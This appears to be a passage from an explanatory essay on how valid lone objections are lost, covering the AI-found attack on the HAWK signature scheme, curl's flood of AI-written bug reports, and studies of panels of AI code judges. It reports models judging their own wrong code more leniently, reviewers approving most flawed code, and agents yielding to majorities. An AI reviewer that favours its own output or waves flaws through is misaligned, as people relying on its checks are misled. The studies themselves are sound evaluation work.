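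On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that roughly halved HAWK's key strength. Claude Mythos Preview found it in about 60 hours for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher. Several copies of the model worked together. One copy considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. If the copies had voted while those two disagreed, the search could have ended there.

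The attack came with code and recovered a key within hours on one server for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a practice target. It reduced the expected work for that version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The attack was still far from practical against the versions proposed for real use. For HAWK-512, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company that followed the discussion on NIST's mailing list.

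The designers withdrew HAWK on July 29. The withdrawal was somewhat less sudden than it looked, because Anthropic had privately sent them the attack in June. Once the attack was public, an outside cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, according to Qtonic Quantum.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that the attack did not completely break HAWK. Larger keys would make it secure again, but too inefficient to compete. Ducas adds that three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

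The same designers had faced a false alarm a month earlier. On June 25, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) described a much more damaging attack in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, which would have made even large keys easy to break. The attack depended on four unproven assumptions, and they were careful not to claim that HAWK was broken. Saarinen (*On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026) spent two days building the attack with help from AI models. It passed a crucial step in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a tiny version of HAWK and in none of 51 attempts on a version twice the size. The problem was the fourth assumption. On June 30, Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the attack was apparently not fast enough.

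### Why did the two warnings fare so differently?

| | Dual_EC_DRBG | HAWK |
|---|---|---|
| What the report demonstrated | Whoever chose the points could hold a key | Code that recovers a key from a small version |
| What it left open | Whether anyone had kept the key | Whether anyone could ever attack the full versions |
| Use at the time | Part of a published standard, with products already built | None outside research |
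| Who decided | NIST, with advice from NSA, which had supplied the method | The designers |
| From public report to withdrawal | Six years and eight months | One day |

Two cases can't show which difference mattered most. Being able to test the attacks probably mattered a great deal, because the two attacks on HAWK came a month apart, targeted the same design and gave opposite results when people tried them. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. Many results can't be tested this way. Anthropic also announced a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but it needs far too many steps for anyone to run. The model found that attack in a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct.

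Demonstrability can't be the whole explanation, though. Anyone could have demonstrated the Dual_EC_DRBG attack in 2007 by choosing their own points and keeping *d*. That would have proved that letting someone else choose the points was dangerous, but NIST did not dispute the mathematics. It wanted evidence about what NSA knew, which no outsider could obtain.

Deployment made withdrawal harder. Removing HAWK from a competition inconvenienced almost nobody, while removing Dual_EC_DRBG would have left NSA's existing devices outside the standard. That is a poor reason to keep a dangerous method, because wider use also means more victims.

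HAWK's designers had an interest in defending years of work, but they had entered a competition meant to find such weaknesses, and other cryptographers could see the evidence. NSA's interest was partly secret, so NIST could not tell whether NSA's advice came from expertise or from a wish to read other people's messages.

### The cost of checking every report

A procedure that takes every lone report seriously invites bad ones. Many companies pay bug bounties, and the curl project paid them until the end of January 2026. In *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes why the project stopped. He and a small team were receiving long, elaborate reports written by AI chatbots, some about functions that did not exist. Fewer than one report in 20 was valid, and someone had to read the others to rule them out.

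In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the rewards gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that the project also threatened to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted its time. The threat may deter spammers, but it could also silence honest people who are unsure, like the participants in the experiment by Braz and colleagues who saw the SQL injection and did not mention it. AI itself was not the problem, since Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good reports that people had written with its help.

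The reports then improved. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that after curl returned to the bounty platform HackerOne in March, without paying rewards, 15 to 16 percent of reports were valid again. Nearly all showed signs of AI assistance, and the number of reports had doubled. In April, Stenberg described a change from a flood of "AI slop" to a "plain security report tsunami" that took hours of work each day. Willison, a programmer and blogger, reposted the remark.

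Ending the rewards may have helped, but AI models were also getting better and the project had changed platforms twice, so the timing alone can't show what caused the improvement.

Better reports did not reduce the work. Suppose a project goes from 100 reports, 5 percent of them valid, to 200 reports, 15.5 percent of them valid. It then has 169 false reports to reject instead of 95, and 31 flaws to repair instead of five. But each check is a better use of time. At 5 percent, checking a report is worthwhile only if missing a real flaw is more than 19 times as bad as a needless check. At 15.5 percent, that threshold falls to about 5.5 times.

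The harm a missed flaw could do depends on the project. In another remark on Willison's blog, on May 26, 2026, Stenberg noted that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. The project could therefore be receiving more correct reports than ever, with each one less serious than the word "vulnerability" suggests.

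Bounty platforms also keep reputation scores, which work as weights. A team can read reports from people with good records first, or limit how many a person with a bad record may send. The penalty for invalid reports affects how often a reporter must be right to keep their score from falling. If a valid report earns 7 points and an invalid one loses 5, that rate is about 42 percent. Someone who is right 15 percent of the time would lose 3.2 points per report on average, even though their reports are about as reliable as curl's usual ones and may well be worth checking. Newcomers have no record, so a project that reads only reports from people with high scores would miss a specialist's first report. Seeded tests could let newcomers earn a score before they find anything.

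### What would work for labelling and preference data?

An AI company could borrow much of this procedure for the comparison between Functions A and B. The specialist would submit the request containing `../` along with the vote. A named person would run it within a few days, and the pair would stay out of the training data until then. If the request returned the password file, the company would label Function A as insecure, however many people preferred it. If the specialist disagreed with the decision, a second specialist from outside the project could review it. If the flag remained unresolved, the company could record it as "disputed", with both sides' reasons.

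The work would be manageable if flags were rare. NVIDIA's preference dataset contained 8,857 comparisons about code. If annotators flagged 5 percent of them and each check took 20 minutes, the checks would take about 148 hours. A company that paid annotators for every flag could end up with far more flags, as curl did with vulnerability reports.

The disclosure deadline is harder to copy, because annotators often work under confidentiality agreements and usually have no right to publish what they see. A company can therefore ignore a flag without anyone outside finding out. Keeping the pair out of training until someone answers the flag puts less pressure on the company, because losing one pair among thousands makes almost no difference to it. An outside auditor with access to unanswered flags would be closer to the coordinator in vulnerability disclosure.

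With disclosure, a second person can also find and report the same flaw, because it stays in a published product until someone repairs it. But reviewers may never see a mislabelled pair again after a company trains a model on it.

Unsafe defaults fit the procedure less well, because there may be no attack to show. Wunder and colleagues included a similar case, a website that lacks the HttpOnly setting. This setting makes it harder for an attacker who has already planted code on a page to steal users' login details, but leaving it out does no damage by itself. Under the official rules, a problem that causes no damage has a severity of "none", but the experts they consulted reported that such problems receive a very wide range of scores in practice.

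A reviewer can still demonstrate what happens under stated conditions. For MongoDB's old default, the reviewer could install the database without changing any settings, connect it to a network, and read the data from another computer without a password. This wouldn't show that any particular customer is exposed, but a company that waited for proof of a victim would repeat NIST's mistake with Dual_EC_DRBG.

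## Do panels of AI judges lose correct objections too?

Panels of AI judges do lose correct objections. Many models tested as judges approve almost everything, so an objection rarely gets enough support to win. Judges from different companies also often miss the same mistake. Other models reject so much sound work that their objections carry little information. Running the code can settle a dispute that more votes cannot, provided the test covers the disputed flaw.

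### Fourteen judges that approved too much

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. They ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5 percent of it invalid, because it suggested something incorrect or referred to code the student had not written.

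Most of the judges accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy barely reflects this weakness because so little of the feedback was invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5 percent, but it also rejected 16.2 percent of the valid feedback.

A majority vote of all 14 judges rejected only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejected an item if at least four judges objected. The veto still accepted 95.5 percent of the valid feedback and rejected 30.9 percent of the invalid feedback, but that left more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback accepted.

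Lowering the threshold further would not have solved the problem. For 26 percent of the invalid feedback, not one of the 14 judges objected, so even a union rule could have caught at most 74 percent. A union rule would also have stopped up to 42 percent of the valid feedback, because all 14 judges accepted only 58 percent of it. (Some of the rest had a missing verdict instead of an objection.)

Four objections was the best threshold for these judges and this task. The researchers found it by comparing different thresholds with the experts' labels. Without those labels, they could not have known whether items with four objections were mostly bad or mostly good. A team with stricter judges would need a higher threshold and its own labelled examples to find it.

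### Why a good average can hide bad items

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, which is easier than catching each invalid item. The next table applies the veto's rates to 1,000 pieces of feedback.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid feedback | 883 | 42 | 925 |
| Invalid feedback | 52 | 23 | 75 |
| Total | 935 | 65 | 1,000 |

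The veto accepts 93.5 percent of the feedback, and 92.5 percent is actually valid. The two figures are close because the veto's mistakes nearly cancel out: it accepts 52 invalid items and rejects 42 valid ones. This estimate might satisfy a company choosing between models, but it would not satisfy a student who receives one of the 52 invalid items.

The researchers improved the estimate further by correcting for each judge's habits. Their method is a regression, which looks for the numbers that best explain the observed results. If *g* is the share of a model's feedback that is valid, a judge should accept this share of it:

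```
accepted = g × (acceptance rate for valid feedback)
         + (1 - g) × (acceptance rate for invalid feedback)
```

Suppose a judge accepts 96 percent of valid feedback and 75 percent of invalid feedback. If it accepts 94 percent of a new model's feedback, then:

```
0.94 = g × 0.96 + (1 - g) × 0.75
g    = (0.94 - 0.75) / (0.96 - 0.75) = 0.905
```

After correction, an estimated 90.5 percent of the feedback is valid. This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the judge's acceptance rate, because a judge this lenient accepts good and bad feedback at similar rates. If it had accepted 93 percent of the feedback instead of 94, the estimate would have fallen to 86 percent.

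The full method jointly estimates 42 numbers, which are the quality of each of 14 models' feedback and two acceptance rates for each of 14 judges. It has 196 observations, one for each pairing of a judge with a model. Expert labels are essential here too, because a judge that accepts 94 percent of the feedback could be perfect if 94 percent of it is valid. The regression therefore penalizes estimates that differ from those based on the labels, most heavily for the judges' ability to reject invalid feedback.

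With no labelled data, the largest error was 15.8 percentage points. With expert labels for one model's feedback, the regression did about as well as the best voting rule. With labels for five models, the largest error fell to 1.2 points. The method assumes a judge is equally good at assessing every model's feedback, so a new model whose mistakes are harder to notice would look better than it is.

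The regression produces one percentage for each model and does not classify individual items, so even a perfect estimate would not show which outvoted objections were correct. A team might learn that 2 percent of its functions are flawed, for example, but it would still have to find them.

### Are newer judges as lenient?

Some do, and others have the opposite problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten recent models review code that the same ten models had written for real Python projects. They paired each of 1,090 wrong implementations with a correct one that the same model wrote for the same request, using hidden tests to determine which was correct. The table shows how much evidence a rejection from each of five reviewers provides.

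| Reviewer | Wrong code rejected | Correct code rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23.0% | 7.8% | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.6% | 3.5% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45.1% | 41.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

Seven of the ten models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones, and their rejections were almost no evidence that an implementation was wrong. If 14 judges each rejected correct code at the highest of these rates, 58 percent, and erred independently, a four-vote veto would reject over 99 percent of it.

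Each of the GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37 to 52 percent of those by other models. A team that has the same model write and review code is therefore likely to lose some of the objections that another model would have raised.

Most of these mistakes were unrelated to security, and they were hard to spot because a capable model had made each one and submitted the work as finished. Reviewers do far better on short programs with planted bugs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) tested six smaller recent models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on such programs in Python and Java. The models accepted only about 1 percent of the buggy programs. They rejected 10.6 percent of the programs labelled correct when asked only for a verdict, and 16.0 percent when also asked for an explanation and a repair.

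AI reviewers of hardware designs show a similar pattern. *RTLReviewBench* (Farrag, 2026) reports that all but one of 12 models missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8 percent of the correct designs when it had to give its verdict before its reasoning, and 19.3 percent when it reasoned first. However, it missed 8.8 percent of the faulty designs when it reasoned first, compared with 1.8 percent when it gave its verdict first.

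Many of the rejections that looked mistaken in Farrag's experiment were right. When the six models were asked to explain and repair programs, 135 programs labelled correct were rejected by at least one model. Of these, 77 had a real defect that the benchmark's tests had missed, although some failed only on extremely large numbers. No one could find a defect in 23 others, and most of the rest were ambiguous. With corrected labels, the share of correct programs rejected fell from 10.6 to 3.7 percent when the models gave only a verdict, and from 16.0 to 5.9 percent when they were also asked for an explanation and repair.

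### Nine judges, about two votes

A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. To measure this, a researcher can record a 1 for every item that a judge gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then calculate how closely the judges' records match. The average correlation between two judges, *r*, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they fail on exactly the same items. The number of effective votes from *k* judges is:

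```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k - 1) × r)

With 9 judges and r = 0.44:
9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 = 1.99
```

Nine judges with these correlated errors provide about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges soon stops helping much, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between judges' errors. With *r* at 0.44, that limit is about 2.27, and 100 judges would be equivalent to 2.24 independent ones.

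The figure of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models picked the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The panel was right 92.7 percent of the time, and its best member 95.5 percent. A panel of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right 99.5 percent of the time.

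On three sets of questions about the logic of short texts, the panel of nine judges was worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. In one set, the judges were wrong on 9.1 percent of the questions on which all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. No method of protecting minority objections can correct those errors, because no judge objected.

Kohli also tested how much of the lost accuracy better weighting could recover. One method gave more weight to judges with better records, which required knowing some correct answers, and another was the Dawid-Skene model. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. At best, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 percent, when independent judges would have reached 96.3. On another set, it did worse than a plain majority. A method that directly accounted for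 the correlations closed 21 percent of the gap on the answer pairs but also fell below the majority elsewhere. Rules that learn from patterns of agreement, such as the inverse version of surprisingly popular voting, use the same votes.

Having more effective votes does not protect a lone objector either. Suppose eight judges have errors that correlate at 0.5, and a ninth makes unrelated errors. The average correlation is 0.39, and the panel is worth 2.2 effective votes, compared with 1.8 if all nine judges' errors correlated at 0.5. The ninth judge adds useful information, but when it objects alone, it still loses eight to one under majority rule.

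Choosing judges from different companies may help, though the evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, but it beat every individual judge. In Kohli's experiment, the gap between within-family and cross-family correlations was much smaller, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

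Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated answers from the same Qwen3 model. Taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3 to 48.2 percent. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested repeated votes on mathematical proofs, holding the share of correct solutions rejected to 5 percent. Going from 16 to 64 votes lowered the share of wrong solutions rejected from 41.4 to 39.7 percent.

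### When two agents outvote one

Agents that debate before they vote also overrule correct minorities. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three agents from different companies answer 1,754 questions, discuss them for two rounds and vote. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of them, about a quarter. The majority was right on 74.3 percent of all questions. Choosing the correct side of every split would have raised accuracy to 84.3 percent, but always siding with the lone agent would have lowered it.

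The researchers trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the vote. It used signs such as whether the lone agent had kept its position throughout and whether it had brought new arguments. The program corrected about four wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled. The researchers tuned its cut-off separately for each set of questions to get the largest gain, so it might do worse on new questions. When another language model read the debate and decided instead, it spoiled more answers than it corrected. The researchers suggest that it shared the debaters' blind spots.

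An objection can also disappear before the vote. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents still represented their original premise internally after giving in to a unanimous majority. A team that records each agent's answer before the discussion, as He and colleagues did, can at least see that an agent disagreed.

### Giving a test one of the seven votes

If judges share blind spots, running the program might provide more independent evidence. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) tested this with 3,241 AI-written solutions to programming problems. Seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judged whether each solution was correct. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running the solution on about a fifth of the problem's tests.

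Replacing one vote can change the result only if the judges split four to three, because a five-to-two majority would still win by at least four to three. On the 525 solutions with a four-to-three split, replacing a randomly chosen judge raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points.

| Method | Solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Majority of seven judges | 82.4% |
| Test replaces a random judge | 84.3% |
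| Test replaces a judge on the winning side | 85.6% |
| Best single judge | 87.2% |
| Test result alone | 87.6% |

The test was more accurate alone than as a member of the panel, because six weaker votes could overrule it. The comparison somewhat favours the test, which was part of the full set of tests used to decide whether a solution was correct. A correct solution could therefore never fail it, whereas a real check could raise false alarms.

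Shu suggests running the test only on close votes, because it cannot change the outcome of others. This avoids five-sixths of the test runs but never helps a lone correct objector in a panel of five or more. If one judge out of seven sees a flaw, the vote is six to one, so the test does not run. Even if it ran and confirmed the flaw, replacing one vote would only make the result five to two.

These cases are common. The panel misjudged 569 solutions, and 370 of those votes were not close. The error rates imply that the panel accepted roughly 265 wrong programs, about 60 of them by four votes to three and about 205 by a wider margin. A rule that checks only close votes would miss all of the 205, though some of those had no objector.

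A union rule would cover a lone objection, as long as the check's result settles the verdict instead of counting as one more vote, but it would require many more checks. The judges disagreed at least slightly on 71 percent of the solutions and split four to three on 16 percent. The extra checks hardly matter in this experiment, because a test took 49 milliseconds and a single judge's verdict took 5.7 seconds, so it would be faster to test every solution and skip the panel. But 71 percent would be far too many to check if each check took an hour of a specialist's time.

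These judges were sometimes too strict. In close votes, the panel rejected 33.7 percent of the correct solutions, compared with 7.5 percent in other votes. About 140 of its 199 mistakes in close votes were rejections of correct code. Rejection rates also varied widely between judges. About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong, but GLM-5-Turbo rejected 10.5 percent of all solutions and Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected 52.6 percent. A minority veto would have made the strict judges' mistakes more damaging.

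The choice of test matters even more for security. Function A would pass an ordinary functional test, which would add one more vote against the specialist. Only a test that sends `../` would support the objection.

### Does it help to call one agent the security expert?

Many systems give each agent a professional role in the hope that the agents will notice different things. The most detailed evidence about such roles comes from medicine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems in which agents play doctors, discuss a case and agree on an answer. The 2026 version covers 14,400 runs on medical questions and images, with models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

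An automated auditor looked for ten kinds of failure in the discussions.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| An agent did not use the specialist knowledge its role called for | 42.73% |
| The final answer relied on an agent's role instead of the evidence | 28.76% |
| The assigned roles did not suit the case | 22.71% |
| The system dropped a correct minority view | 5.11% |

The third figure covers only systems that choose the roles for each case. The last figure may look low because it is a share of all cases, including those in which every agent agreed or the minority was wrong. It does not show how often a correct minority lost. The rate was about 4 percent when the system first combined the agents' views and 17 to 19 percent in the second and third rounds. Cases that reach a later round are probably harder and more disputed, so the extra discussion may not have caused the increase.

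The auditor was itself an AI model. Medical experts reviewed 200 failures it had reported and 200 cases it had cleared, and they disagreed with 48 of the reports and 6 of the clearances. The percentages in the table are therefore approximate.

Two of the cases show why a role is a poor substitute for evidence. In one, an agent with the role of radiologist correctly noticed enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but two other agents considered them normal and the system followed the majority. In the other, two specialists agreed on an answer about a pelvic scan and the radiologist disagreed. The system followed the radiologist because of the role, without checking the scan. Always trusting the radiologist would have kept the correct objection in the first case but repeated the failure in the second.

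Telling an agent that it is a security expert could still help, because it asks the model to look for security flaws. A similar request helped human reviewers and some coding models. But the role cannot give the model knowledge it lacks, and an agent that uses the same model as the others may miss the same flaws. If the system gives the expert extra weight, its false alarms will do more harm. Zhu and colleagues advise against trusting an agent more because of its specialist label unless its reasoning shows the relevant expertise.

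A team can test a security reviewer role before relying on it by running the same model with and without the role on vulnerable functions and their repaired copies. MultiVer's four agents would fail this test because they flagged vulnerable and repaired functions about equally often. An agent that can also run an attack is more likely to help.
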